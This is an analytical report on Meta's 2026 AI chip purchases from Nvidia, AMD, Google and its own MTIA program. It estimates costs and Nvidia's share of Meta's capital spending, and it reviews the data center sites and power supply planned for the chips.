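- **The schedule.** Meta will deploy the chips "over the next few years", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Deepens Nvidia Ties With Pact for ‘Millions’ of Chips* (2026). The companies gave no dates for the GPUs and only the tentative 2027 date for Vera CPUs.
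- **The cancellation terms.** Meta may owe Nvidia nothing if it reduces its plans, or it may have to pay for chips it no longer wants.

Some of the orders are probably binding, since servers were among the main items in Meta's non-cancelable contracts at the end of March. But Meta didn't say how much of the total value of those contracts was for Nvidia's products, so the total doesn't show how much of the February plan is binding.

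### The October expansion

On October 26, 2026, five days after Meta's third-quarter results, the companies announced that they would expand the partnership. They again gave no price, number of chips or schedule. The wording was mostly cautious too. According to Nvidia:

- Meta "intends to expand" its use of Nvidia equipment, including Vera Rubin systems and Vera CPUs for AI agents.
- Meta "will also deploy" Spectrum-X and BlueField-4.
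- The companies "intend" to work together on making Meta's Muse models faster and cheaper to train and run.
- They "will also consider" using two more Nvidia products: OpenShell, for running agents safely, and Sentry, for monitoring what agents do.

Nvidia will also invest $3 billion in Meta's shares.

Meta's plans for Vera CPUs changed the most after February. In February, Buck said Meta had tried Vera and that the results looked "very promising". In March, Nvidia named Meta among the customers working with it to deploy the chip. By October, Meta intended to expand its use of Vera, a clearer commitment than the "potential" for large-scale use in 2027 mentioned in the February announcement. The October announcement gave no new date.

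The main new piece of hardware was BlueField-4, a data processing unit. It takes over background jobs from the server's CPU, such as moving data, managing storage and enforcing security rules, which leaves more of the CPU for running agents' tools. It also lets the data center's owner keep security controls on a separate chip, where faulty or malicious software on the main CPU can't easily reach them.

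The work on Muse could matter more to Meta's costs. Muse takes a lot of computing power to run, and Nvidia says agents can use up to 15 times as many tokens as older AI applications. Engineers can reduce the cost per token by storing the model's numbers with fewer digits, handling more users' requests at once, or saving intermediate results so that the model doesn't reprocess the whole conversation at every step.

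Suppose a server costs $100 an hour to own and run, and produces 10,000 tokens per second. A million tokens then cost about $2.78. If better software doubles the server's output, the cost falls to $1.39 without any new chips.

Cheaper inference might not reduce Meta's spending. Meta says it is short of computing power, and it could use the savings to offer Muse to more people or give it longer tasks. The work could also make Meta more dependent on Nvidia, because software tuned for one company's chips usually has to be adapted to run well on another's.

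The companies had already done some work of this kind. In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an AI model that anyone can download. Nvidia said the model ran at 20,000 tokens per second on a single GPU after optimization. But Glimmer is a fairly small model for personal computers and similar devices, so its speed is of little use in estimating the cost of running Muse for a billion people.

### Deliveries so far

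Nvidia is now shipping the newer chips in large numbers, but there is little public evidence of how many have reached Meta. In July 2026 Nvidia said Vera Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, but it didn't name Meta. The first Vera CPU systems went to Anthropic, OpenAI, Oracle and SpaceXAI, and Nvidia delivered the first one for Amazon's cloud business in August.

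Sales of the Vera Rubin platform then rose quickly, bringing in $20 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). On November 17, Nvidia announced that the Vera Rubin NVL72 had shipped. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reported that hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centers, got the platform into production in about a month, half the time that Grace Blackwell took. Meta is a hyperscaler and could easily be one of these customers, but the article doesn't establish this.

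Meta has Blackwell GPUs, including the 83,000 in its Catalina cluster. It probably ordered many of them before February, and neither company has said whether they count toward the "millions".

Nvidia announced on November 12 that Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, had resigned. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer and now also interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia's customers and suppliers were "100% behind us". Nvidia still plans to release an improved Vera Rubin in 2027 and its next generation, Feynman, in 2028. Neither company appears to have announced any change to the Meta agreement.

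## How much of Meta's budget goes to Nvidia?

Nvidia probably receives $20-42 billion of Meta's 2026 capital spending, or about 15-30% of the total. This is an estimate because neither company has published the price of the February agreement or said how much Meta pays Nvidia each year. The low end comes from multiplying a likely number of chips by a likely price, and the high end comes from Meta's share of Nvidia's sales.

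### What analysts said the deal was worth

Most analysts who valued the deal in February put it in the tens of billions of dollars, without publishing a calculation. Ben Bajarin of Creative Strategies said it was "certainly in the tens of billions", according to *Meta expands Nvidia deal to use millions of AI chips* (juliachencoding, 2026), a blog's copy of a CNBC report. He also expected "a good portion of Meta's capex" to go toward the Nvidia equipment. The Decoder gave his estimate only as "billions".

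The Decoder reported that The Register expected the deal to add tens of billions to Nvidia's "bottom line". Strictly, that means profit, which would require even larger sales to Meta, but the phrase was probably meant loosely. SiliconANGLE also cited unnamed analysts who valued the deal in the tens of billions.

The most specific figure is in Global Finance's *Nvidia-Meta Pact Signals New AI Era Of Scale—And Power Constraints*, where unnamed analysts suggest around $50 billion or more. The article doesn't say how many years that covers. Over three years, $50 billion would be about $17 billion a year, or 12% of the $140 billion midpoint of Meta's 2026 forecast. Over five years, it would be $10 billion a year, or 7%.

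Trader Insights Media, an investor newsletter, multiplied 500,000 chips by $25,000-40,000, its price range for Nvidia's H100 GPU, to get $12-20 billion. Both inputs look too low. Nvidia said "millions" of GPUs. The H100 is older than Blackwell, and the newsletter itself expects Rubin GPUs to cost more. At the same prices, two million GPUs would cost $50-80 billion.

### A worked estimate

Nvidia doesn't publish list prices for its data center GPUs, and its largest customers negotiate their own. A range of $30,000-50,000 per GPU is a reasonable assumption for Blackwell and Rubin, since it starts and ends somewhat above the newsletter's range for the H100. The calculation then has three steps:

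1. Two million GPUs, the fewest that "millions" can mean, cost $60-100 billion.
2. Spread evenly over three years, that is $20-33 billion a year.
3. Divided by $140 billion, that is 14-24% of Meta's 2026 capex.

The table starts from the middle of the price range and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Total cost | Cost per year | Share of $140 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 2 million GPUs at $40,000 over three years | $80 billion | $26.7 billion | 19% |
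| $30,000 per GPU | $60 billion | $20.0 billion | 14% |
| $50,000 per GPU | $100 billion | $33.3 billion | 24% |
| 3 million GPUs | $120 billion | $40.0 billion | 29% |
| "GPU" means a die, so 1 million packages | $40 billion | $13.3 billion | 10% |
| Delivery over two years | $80 billion | $40.0 billion | 29% |
| Delivery over five years | $80 billion | $16.0 billion | 11% |
| Meta rents a quarter of the GPUs | $60 billion | $20.0 billion | 14% |

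The number of GPUs is the most uncertain input, because "millions" has no upper limit and it's unclear what Nvidia was counting. Each Blackwell or Rubin GPU is a package containing two dies, the large pieces of silicon that do the calculating, and Nvidia has at times counted each die as a GPU. The 72 in NVL72 is the number of packages in that rack, which has 144 dies. If Nvidia meant dies when it said "millions", the minimum purchase would be half as large.

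If the CPUs, switches and network cards in the deal add $20,000 per GPU, the cost in the starting case rises from $80 billion to $120 billion, or 29% of the budget. But a customer of Meta's size can probably get a discount.

Three years is a guess at what "the next few years" means, and Meta is unlikely to spend the same amount each year. Vera Rubin sales didn't grow quickly until the second half of 2026, so more of the cost may fall in 2027. Meta's total capex will probably be higher that year too. If it grows at the rate forecast for the whole industry, it will reach $213 billion, and $26.7 billion would be only 13% of that.

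Meta will get some of the GPUs through Nvidia's cloud partners, which should keep their cost out of capex, but Nvidia didn't say how many, according to TechInformed. The last row of the table assumes a quarter of them, purely as an illustration.

Meta's deal with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, offers a rough check on the price. A week after the Nvidia announcement, Meta agreed to buy 6 GW of AMD equipment, potentially worth more than $100 billion, or about $17 billion per gigawatt, according to figures in Fortune (2026). In Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026), AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, would say only that the price was "double-digit billions" per gigawatt, which is consistent with that estimate.

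If each Nvidia GPU needs about 2 kilowatts, counting its share of the CPUs, network and cooling, two million of them would need 4 GW. At AMD's price, 4 GW of equipment would cost about $67 billion, which is within the $60-100 billion range. Nvidia can usually charge more than AMD, so its equipment would probably cost more.

### Checking the estimate against Nvidia's sales

Meta accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's revenue when the companies announced the deal, Bloomberg reported. That figure gives a second way to estimate Nvidia's share of Meta's budget, without guessing the number or price of the chips.

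Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. If Meta still accounted for 9% of that, it bought about $10.4 billion of Nvidia's products. Meta's capex was $34.9 billion in the third quarter, which covers almost the same period, so about 30% of it would have gone to Nvidia. The same calculation for a year earlier gives about $5 billion out of $19.4 billion, a little over a quarter.

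If the 30% share held for all of 2026, Meta would spend $42 billion of its $140 billion with Nvidia. This is well above the $20-33 billion from counting chips, but the 9% covers everything Nvidia sells to Meta, including networking equipment and chips Meta ordered before February. Meta may also be buying more than two million GPUs. At $42 billion a year for three years, it could buy about 3.1 million at $40,000 each.

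The 9% figure may be out of date, though. Nvidia's sales doubled in a year, and if its other customers' purchases grew faster than Meta's, Meta's share of those sales fell. If Meta accounted for 6% of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter, its purchases would be $6.9 billion, or 20% of Meta's capex. The timing is also inexact, because Nvidia can record a sale before Meta pays for the finished server.

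Nvidia's filings are not much help here. US accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue, and at 9% Meta would fall just below that threshold. Nvidia also sells many chips to manufacturers that build servers for companies like Meta, and the manufacturer can count as the customer even though Meta ends up with the chips.

The sales figures also make the highest estimates less likely. Buying four million GPUs at $50,000 each over three years would cost about $67 billion a year. That is 14% of Nvidia's annual revenue at the October quarter's rate, so Meta would have to become a much more important customer than it was in February.

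A purchase that large would barely fit in Meta's budget. If servers and network assets make up about 62% of the 2026 budget, the same share as in Meta's past spending on property, Meta would spend about $87 billion on them. After $67 billion for Nvidia, only $20 billion would remain for AMD's GPUs, Meta's own chips, ordinary servers and any memory that Meta buys separately. Chips could take a larger share of new spending than in the past, but Meta is also putting up a lot of buildings.

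The deal is a much larger part of Meta's budget than of Nvidia's business. At $20-33 billion a year, it would be 4-7% of Nvidia's revenue at the latest quarterly rate. Nvidia also earns money from Meta indirectly when cloud companies buy its GPUs and rent them to Meta. The 9% probably excludes this money, because the cloud companies are Nvidia's customers for those chips.

### What Meta has committed to buy

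Meta's quarterly filings disclose the total value of contracts it can't cancel. If Meta had placed a firm order for the whole Nvidia deal in February, the March 31 total should include it.

The March figures below come from Meta's SEC filing. BTW Media reported the June total, and Rijo (2026) reported the September total in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*. The later figures for 2027 come from 金融界.

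| Date in 2026 | Non-cancelable contracts | Amount due in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| March 31 | $237.67 billion | $47.65 billion |
| June 30 | $349.31 billion | $81.7 billion |
| September 30 | $454.52 billion | $121.4 billion |

Much of the Nvidia deal was probably not yet a firm order at the end of March. An order for $60-100 billion would have been 25-42% of the March total, which is possible, but the payments due in 2027 are harder to fit. If Meta owed Nvidia $20-33 billion that year, only $14-28 billion of the $47.65 billion due would have been left for cloud rental, data centers, other servers and consumer hardware.

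The stock-tracking website Belcourt reported that Meta's contractual commitments rose by $107 billion in the first quarter, which it attributed to multiyear cloud deals and infrastructure agreements. The infrastructure agreements could include Nvidia's chips, but an order near the top of the range would leave very little of that increase for everything else Meta signed that quarter.

By September, the estimated $20-33 billion was only 16-27% of what Meta owed for 2027. Meta may have turned more of the February plan into firm orders by then. Ordering in stages would be a sensible way to buy chips over several years, since Meta could reserve supply early and settle quantities closer to delivery. But cloud rental, electricity or AMD's chips could also have increased Meta's commitments for 2027.

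The totals can also leave out part of an agreement. When a contract's price or quantity can vary, Meta counts only the minimum it can determine, according to 凤凰网's *Meta开启AI超级投入，未来支出承诺逼近7000亿美元* (2026). If Meta agreed to buy at least 200,000 GPUs but expected to buy two million, the total would include only the 200,000.

Meta disclosed in the March filing that it had set aside $5 billion of its cash under a multiyear purchase agreement and can't use the money for anything else until it meets its obligations to the seller. Meta didn't name the seller, which could be Nvidia. A chip designer might want such a guarantee before reserving factory capacity, but a memory maker or an energy company might also want one.

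News reports often quote much larger totals. The $825 billion that 金融界 reported for September combines the $454.5 billion above with the leases that haven't started and up to $14.7 billion of possible cloud purchases. The leases give little indication of spending on Nvidia's chips, and Meta may not have to buy all of the cloud capacity, because the provider can sell it to other customers.

These totals can't be added to capex without counting some purchases twice. If Meta ordered $10 billion of GPUs in March and paid for them in November, the order would be included in its commitments on March 31, June 30 and September 30. It would then move to capex in the fourth quarter, so the same $10 billion would be in both the September commitments and capex for the year.

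### Did the deal increase the budget?

The Nvidia deal almost certainly comes out of Meta's 2026 budget rather than adding to it. Meta published its first forecast for the year 20 days before the companies announced the deal, and it didn't change the forecast when it announced either the Nvidia deal or the AMD deal.

When Meta did raise the forecast, in April, it cited component prices and data center costs and did not mention buying more chips.

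The increases in Meta's forecast also seem too small for the deal to have added $20-33 billion to 2026 spending. An addition of that size should have raised the midpoint of the forecast from $125 billion to $145-158 billion. The midpoint had reached only $140 billion by October, and higher prices explain part of that rise.

Meta's January forecast range may already have included the Nvidia purchase, so the order of events doesn't prove that Meta set its budget before deciding which chips to buy. Companies usually negotiate contracts of this size for months, so Meta probably knew roughly what it planned to buy when it published the forecast. If so, the deal could be one reason the forecast was so far above Meta's 2025 spending.

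The October expansion supports this explanation. Meta updated its capex forecast only five days before the companies announced the expansion, so its finance staff almost certainly knew about the talks and could allow for any extra spending in 2026. Meta could have done the same in January, although the gap then was 20 days.

SiliconANGLE reported that, before the deal, Meta had already committed to spending $600 billion on AI infrastructure by 2028. A $60-100 billion purchase would be 10-17% of that. Even without this agreement, Meta would have needed a very large supply of chips, and it might have bought many of the same GPUs from Nvidia in smaller orders.

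Some of the April increase may still go to Nvidia. Its GPUs contain a lot of memory, and if Nvidia passed on the higher cost of that memory, Meta would pay more for the same number of GPUs. The deal could also add to spending after 2026.

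## Which other chips is Meta buying or designing?

Meta also buys GPUs and CPUs from AMD, designs its own AI chips with Broadcom, and uses chips from Google. It depends on Nvidia least for choosing which posts and ads to show people, which its own chips already do on a large scale, and probably most for training large AI models. Meta has more alternatives on the way for running those models, but its own new chips for this won't reach data centers until 2027.

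### AMD's GPUs

Meta's agreement with AMD, dated February 24, 2026, covers several generations of AMD's Instinct GPUs over several years. AMD (2026) called the agreement "definitive", but the 6 GW figure is a ceiling because Meta agreed to deploy "up to" that amount. The companies gave a schedule only for the first gigawatt, for which shipments are due to start in the second half of 2026.

That first gigawatt will use a version of AMD's MI450 GPU customized for Meta, in racks called Helios. Like Nvidia's NVL72, a Helios rack holds 72 GPUs. At about 2 kilowatts per GPU, 1 GW is enough for 500,000 GPUs in about 6,900 racks.

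Meta's AMD deal may cost less than the $100 billion that Fortune reported. The Manila Times' *Meta signs multi-billion-dollar deal to rent Google AI chips* (2026) gave a maximum of $60 billion, or $10 billion per gigawatt. Two million Nvidia GPUs need roughly 4 GW. At the lower price, 4 GW of AMD equipment would cost $40 billion instead of $67 billion.

AMD also gave Meta a warrant, or right, to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, at $0.01 each. Meta earns this right in stages, starting with shipments for the first gigawatt and continuing as its purchases approach 6 GW. It can buy the shares only if AMD's share price also reaches certain levels and Meta meets technical and commercial milestones.

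The warrant works like a volume discount that AMD gives in shares. If Meta earned all 160 million shares and they traded at $200, they would be worth $32 billion, or about a third of a $100 billion purchase. AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost, because each would own a smaller part of the company. The warrant gives Meta a reason to move work from Nvidia to AMD, but the shares could be worth much less, or Meta might never earn most of them.

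GPUs are flexible, so AMD's can do any of Meta's AI work if the software is good enough. Meta has used them for harder tasks over time. In a July 2026 account of the partnership, AMD said the companies used the MI300X to learn how to run Instinct GPUs at Meta's scale, then extended the work to training with the MI350 series, including training the models that rank and recommend posts.

There is less evidence that Meta trains its largest models on AMD's chips. When Zuckerberg announced the February deal, he talked about "efficient inference compute". In October he said AMD had helped build the computing power "that's running our frontier models" (Dina, 2026, *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*). Both comments suggest inference more than training.

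Meta and AMD expanded their partnership on October 27, the day after Meta and Nvidia expanded theirs, and AMD agreed to invest $1 billion in Meta's shares. By then Meta had installed its first Helios racks and was testing them. AMD expected wider deployment "in the near future" but gave no date or number of systems, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Says Meta Is Testing Helios Systems* (2026). Well into the second half of 2026, the public evidence for the first gigawatt was a few racks in testing.

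### AMD's CPUs

Meta depends much less on Nvidia for CPUs. It has deployed millions of AMD's EPYC server CPUs over several generations, while Nvidia is a new CPU supplier to its data centers. EPYC chips also run the computing environments behind Muse, according to 杨 (2026), in *AMD 宣布向 Meta 投资 10 亿美元深化 AI 基础设施合作*. Nvidia wants its Vera CPUs to do the same kind of work.

In July, Meta was testing Venice, AMD's next EPYC CPU, and preparing to deploy it at scale. It is also working with AMD on Venice's successor, Verano. If Meta keeps its programs for both EPYC and Nvidia's Arm-based CPUs, it can compare prices each time it buys.

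### Meta's own chips

Meta has designed AI chips since 2023 under the name MTIA, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator. Broadcom helps design them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Meta (2026) said that by March 2026 it had deployed hundreds of thousands of the chips and used them for inference on both ordinary posts and ads.

Recommendation was a sensible place to start because Meta scores posts and ads for billions of people with models it wrote itself, so even a small saving per score adds up. Li said some of these workloads "really are very customized to us", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Develop Custom Chips to Train Its AI Models* (2026). Recommendation models also tend to spend a lot of time looking up stored data about users and posts, which can leave a GPU designed for heavy arithmetic partly idle.

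Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years*, published on March 11, 2026, described four newer chips. The table combines that roadmap with later reports. Its power figures come from Wccftech's *Meta ‘Sprays Out’ Four MTIA AI Chips in Two Years*.

| Chip | Main job | Power per chip | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Training recommendation models | 800 watts | In use by March 2026 |
| MTIA 400 | Recommendation and generative AI | 1,200 watts | Lab tests finished by March 2026 |
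| MTIA 450 ("Arke") | Generative AI inference | 1,400 watts | First samples arrived in September 2026; deployment planned for the first half of 2027 |
| MTIA 500 ("Astrid") | Generative AI inference | 1,700 watts | Due in data centers in late 2027 |

(Generative AI means models that produce text, images or other content, such as the ones behind chatbots.)

In July 2026, Reuters reported that Meta would put an MTIA chip into production in September (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September*). The chip was probably the MTIA 400, because Meta didn't receive its first 12 samples of the MTIA 450 until September 1.

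Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Meta’s New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027* that those samples performed within 2-3% of what Meta's simulations had predicted, and that engineers ran models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba on them right away. These results show only that the chip works as designed. Meta still needed months of debugging and tuning, and TSMC still had to increase production.

Meta's April 14 agreement with Broadcom is part of the MTIA program. Meta committed to an initial deployment of more than 1 GW, with further generations planned through 2029. If these chips also need about 2 kilowatts each, 1 GW would power around 500,000 of them.

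Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was on Meta's board when the companies made the deal. He agreed to leave when his term ended, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026).

In September, Meta engineering vice president Yee Jiun Song said the company had committed to deploying more than 1 GW of its own chips over the next 12 months, according to 杨, in *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*. This probably overlaps heavily with the Broadcom commitment, so the two figures shouldn't be added. Meta aims to have 14 GW of computing capacity by 2027, according to The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026), so 1 GW is about 7% of its goal.

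### Why a specialized chip can be cheaper, and why it is a gamble

Meta designed the MTIA 450 and 500 primarily for inference, although they can do other work too. Chipmakers usually design general-purpose AI chips for the hardest job, training large models, so a company that uses them only for inference pays for some features it doesn't need.

The main difference is memory speed, which often limits inference. Suppose a chip has to read 100 gigabytes of a model's data for each step, which can produce a token for many users at once. The MTIA 400's memory can deliver about 9.2 terabytes per second, so the chip can do at most about 92 steps per second. Meta doubled the memory speed in the MTIA 450, which raises the limit to about 184.

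The newer chip uses only 17% more power, so it could produce about 70% more tokens per watt when memory is the bottleneck. Meta also added new number formats that use fewer digits, but it has to make sure the lower precision doesn't make the answers worse.

According to Duprey (2026), in *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027*, a major bank estimated that MTIA could save Meta $8.5 billion that year. If Meta deployed 500,000 chips, that would be $17,000 per chip, which is plausible if an Nvidia GPU costs $30,000-50,000. But the full saving would be hard to achieve in 2027 because Meta will install the new chips gradually.

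Meta says its engineers design chips around a forecast of what its AI models will need, and that the chips often reach production two years after design starts. The risk is that the models will have changed by then. Meta designed the MTIA 300, for example, for recommendation models, which were its main AI workload before generative AI took off.

Suppose a specialized chip costs $10,000, and a general-purpose chip that does the same work costs $13,000. If changes in AI models make the specialized chip 23% less productive but don't affect the general-purpose chip, the price advantage is gone. If the specialized chip can't run the new models at all, Meta has wasted the money unless it can find other work for the chip.

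Meta tries to reduce this risk by releasing a new chip about every six months. It builds each one from chiplets, small pieces of silicon that engineers can replace separately, and the MTIA 400, 450 and 500 all fit the same racks. Meta can therefore correct a bad forecast sooner, but it can't change the chips it has already installed.

Meta had also planned a chip called Olympus for 2028-2029 that would handle both training and inference. Song said Meta cancelled it partly because of cost, and that paying about 30% more for a chip that did both would be unacceptable at a scale of several gigawatts. At $10 billion of chips per gigawatt, a 30% premium on 3 GW would be $9 billion.

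### Google's TPUs

In February 2026 The Information reported that Meta had agreed to rent Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) for several billion dollars. TPUs are AI chips that Google designed for its own data centers and also rents out through its cloud. Meta planned to use them to train and run its next large language models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google and Meta reportedly strike new, multibillion-dollar AI chip deal* (2026). Meta and Google declined to comment to Reuters.

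Meta's deal to rent Google's TPUs matters more than its size suggests because it covers training, where Meta has the fewest alternatives to Nvidia. Google already trains its own leading models on TPUs, so Meta knows the chips can handle the work. The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs* described Nvidia as Meta's usual GPU supplier for training. It also reported that Meta was considering buying TPUs for its own data centers from 2027.

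That happened sooner than planned. TPUs were running in Meta's data centers by October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. If Meta bought those chips, their cost counts as capex, unlike the cost of the cloud rental.

Software had been one of the main obstacles to switching chip suppliers. Most AI developers, including Meta's, write their models with PyTorch, a set of programming tools that Meta created. On October 20 Google and Meta released TorchTPU, free software that lets PyTorch models run directly on TPUs (Simpson, 2026, *Introducing TorchTPU*). MTIA chips also run PyTorch models without a rewrite, and Meta already runs some models on both MTIA chips and GPUs. Engineers still have to tune a model for each chip to get the best speed, but switching suppliers should now take much less work.

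### Did Meta turn to Nvidia because its own chips fell short?

When Meta announced the Nvidia deal, SiliconANGLE suggested it was bad news for MTIA, Meta's in-house chips. Meta had planned to roll out a chip for training AI models in 2026, and the Financial Times reported "technical challenges" with Meta's new chips. On this reading, Meta needed millions of GPUs because its own chips weren't ready.

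Later events partly support this. In March, Li still hoped to develop chips that could train future AI models, but by September Meta had cancelled Olympus. Song attributed the cancellation to cost, although companies have little reason to publicize technical problems. According to *Meta reportedly ends custom chip development work with Samsung* (Farooqui, 2026), Meta also suspended a separate chip project with Samsung, for unclear reasons.

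Meta uses hundreds of thousands of its own chips, including the MTIA 300, which trains recommendation models. The schedule for the MTIA 450 has changed little since March, from "early 2027" to the first half of that year. Meta's trouble with its own chips is mostly in training large models, where it has none in large-scale use and has dropped its main plan for one.

MTIA delays also don't fully explain the Nvidia deal, because it is so large. Two million Nvidia GPUs would need about 4 GW, while Meta's first commitment for its own new chips was a little over 1 GW. Even if every MTIA chip had arrived on time, Meta would probably have needed a lot of GPUs. It might have ordered more of its own chips if MTIA had been more successful, but probably not four times as many so quickly.

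The other reading is that Meta is buying from several suppliers because it can't get enough computing power from one, and because competition helps it negotiate. Meta (2026) said the AMD deal would make its infrastructure "more resilient and flexible". The timing of the deals also fits this reading. Meta made deals with Nvidia, AMD and Google within ten days of each other, and extended the Broadcom partnership seven weeks later. In October it expanded the Nvidia and AMD partnerships on consecutive days, after the good early results from the MTIA 450.

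The best evidence of Meta's bargaining power is AMD's warrant, which offered Meta up to a tenth of the company to win its business. Neither Meta nor Nvidia has disclosed a discount, so there is no similar evidence that Meta got a better price from Nvidia. Nvidia also had less reason to offer one because it was selling everything it could make.

Buying from several companies protects Meta less well against a general shortage than against a problem at one supplier. TSMC makes the main AI chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Meta, and these chips all need high-bandwidth memory from the same three manufacturers. If TSMC or the memory makers fell behind, all of Meta's suppliers could run short of chips at once.

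The second reading explains more of what Meta has done, but the first is mostly right about training. Meta can already move a lot of recommendation work away from Nvidia, and it should be able to do the same with much of its generative AI inference if the MTIA 450 and Helios arrive on schedule. For training its largest models, TPUs look like the most credible alternative for now, but Meta gets those from Google, a direct competitor in AI and advertising.

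The table separates the chips Meta already uses from those it has only planned or started testing. Most of AMD's 6 GW has no delivery date.

| Supplier | Announced volume | Agreement dates in 2026 | Already in use | Planned or in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | "Millions" | February 17, expanded October 26 | Blackwell GPUs, including a cluster of 83,000 | More Blackwell and Rubin GPUs over the next few years |
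| AMD GPUs | Up to 6 GW | February 24, expanded October 27 | MI300 and MI350 GPUs | First Helios racks in testing; shipments for the first gigawatt due to start in the second half of 2026 |
| AMD CPUs | No total given | February 24, expanded October 27 | Millions of EPYC chips | Venice, followed by Verano |
| Meta's MTIA, with Broadcom | More than 1 GW at first | April 14 | Hundreds of thousands of chips, mainly for recommendation | MTIA 450 in the first half of 2027; MTIA 500 in late 2027 |
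| Google TPUs | Several billion dollars of rental, according to press reports | Reported February 26 | TPUs in Meta's own data centers by October | Training and running Meta's next large language models |

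## Where will the chips run, and how much power will they need?

Two million Nvidia GPUs would need about 5 GW of power. Meta plans about 9 GW at five large sites in Ohio, Louisiana, Texas, Indiana and Alberta, but only about 0.5 GW was running there at the end of August 2026, and most of the rest won't open until 2028 or later. Until then, Meta will have to put many of its chips in older or leased data centers and rent others from cloud companies.

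### The five sites

The table combines Meta's announcements with estimates by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks data center construction through satellite images and public records. The estimates come from Epoch AI's pages *Meta Prometheus* and *Meta Hyperion*.

| Site | Planned power | Cost | Opening | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | 1 GW | $38.7 billion (Epoch AI's estimate) | In stages, from late 2025 to mid-2028 | 471 megawatts running in August 2026 |
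| Hyperion, Richland Parish, Louisiana | 5 GW | More than $50 billion | First 1.1 GW by the end of 2028 (Epoch AI's estimate) | Under construction, with nothing running |
| El Paso, Texas | 1 GW | More than $10 billion | 2028, Meta's original target | Joint venture with BlackRock announced in July 2026 |
| Lebanon, Indiana | 1 GW | More than $10 billion | Late 2027 or early 2028 | Construction began in February 2026 |
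| Sturgeon County, Alberta | 1 GW | $9.1 billion | Mid-2028 to mid-2029, from the expected building time | Announced in July 2026 |

Prometheus is the only one in use. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that it was "coming online in '26", according to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Will Build Gigawatt-Size Data Centers* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that 368 megawatts were running by January 2026 and 471 by the end of August, and it expected 676 by the end of November. Epoch AI doesn't expect the full gigawatt until mid-2028, while Meta's target is the end of 2026, according to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* (2026).

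The August estimate rests partly on infrared video from a drone. Roof vents were hot on four buildings in a group of six, and turbines making up about 69% of the neighboring gas plant's capacity were running. The two observations are consistent, since four out of six is 67%.

Those six buildings are weatherproof tents, which Meta used to save time. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reported that the tents have prefabricated power and cooling modules and no backup diesel generators. The rest of Prometheus consists of more tents, ordinary data center buildings, and space owned by other data center companies.

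Hyperion will be much bigger. When construction began in December 2024, Meta planned to spend $10 billion on a site of more than 2 GW. In July 2026 it raised the plan to 5 GW and more than $50 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. Quartz (2026) put the budget before that expansion at $27 billion.

By September 2026, three of Hyperion's first nine buildings were complete and their cooling equipment was almost ready. The other six ranged from nearly finished to little more than an outline on the ground. Epoch AI projects 2.1 GW at the site by the end of 2029 and gives no date for the other 3 GW.

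Meta expects to open its site in Lebanon, Indiana, at the end of 2027 or in early 2028 (Bloomberg Law, *Meta to Spend More Than $10 Billion on Indiana-Based Data Center*, 2026). Its Alberta site will take two to three years to build (Collins, *Meta announces its first data center in Canada*, 2026) and will be its largest outside the United States (Associated Press, *Meta plans billions for first AI data center in Canada*, 2026). Meta hopes to expand the Alberta site to 1.8 GW (ServerNews, *Meta построит в Альберте свой первый канадский ЦОД и газовую электростанцию*, 2026). Meta will invest more than $10 billion in El Paso (Verdict, 2026).

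Meta's announced costs come to about $10 billion per gigawatt at each of the four sites where it has announced a cost. Epoch AI's estimates for Prometheus and Hyperion are much higher, at about $38 billion per gigawatt. The Next Web projects a similar figure for Hyperion, $40 billion or more per gigawatt, in *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana*.

The difference is probably the servers, since Meta's figures seem to cover mainly land, buildings, power equipment and cooling. If two million Nvidia GPUs cost $80-120 billion, depending on what comes with them, that is $19-29 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, which would account for most of the gap. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, all 5 GW of Hyperion would cost about $190 billion, more than Meta's capex budget for 2026.

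### Power is the main limit on speed

Meta has put up buildings at Prometheus faster than it can supply them with electricity. Twelve tents in the northern part of the site looked finished in August 2026, but they had no power. Epoch AI expected a gas plant called Socrates North to supply six of them by the end of November. The other six may not get power until the third quarter of 2028, from another plant called Socrates the Younger.

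Data centers usually get their electricity from the public grid. For a site this large, the utility has to study the effect on other customers and often build new lines and substations, which can take years. Meta can avoid some of that wait by having gas plants built next to its computers.

Cleanview, a service that tracks energy and data center projects, reports that Meta applied in early 2025 to build the first plant, Socrates South. Ohio regulators approved it that June, and its turbines were running by the end of August 2026. That is less than 15 months from approval to operation, which is very fast for a power plant of up to 200 megawatts.

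Socrates South and Socrates North also have 45 battery containers each. Cleanview estimates that each set can deliver about 86 megawatts. Batteries are useful at an AI site because thousands of GPUs can start or stop calculating at the same moment, and gas turbines can't adjust their output that quickly.

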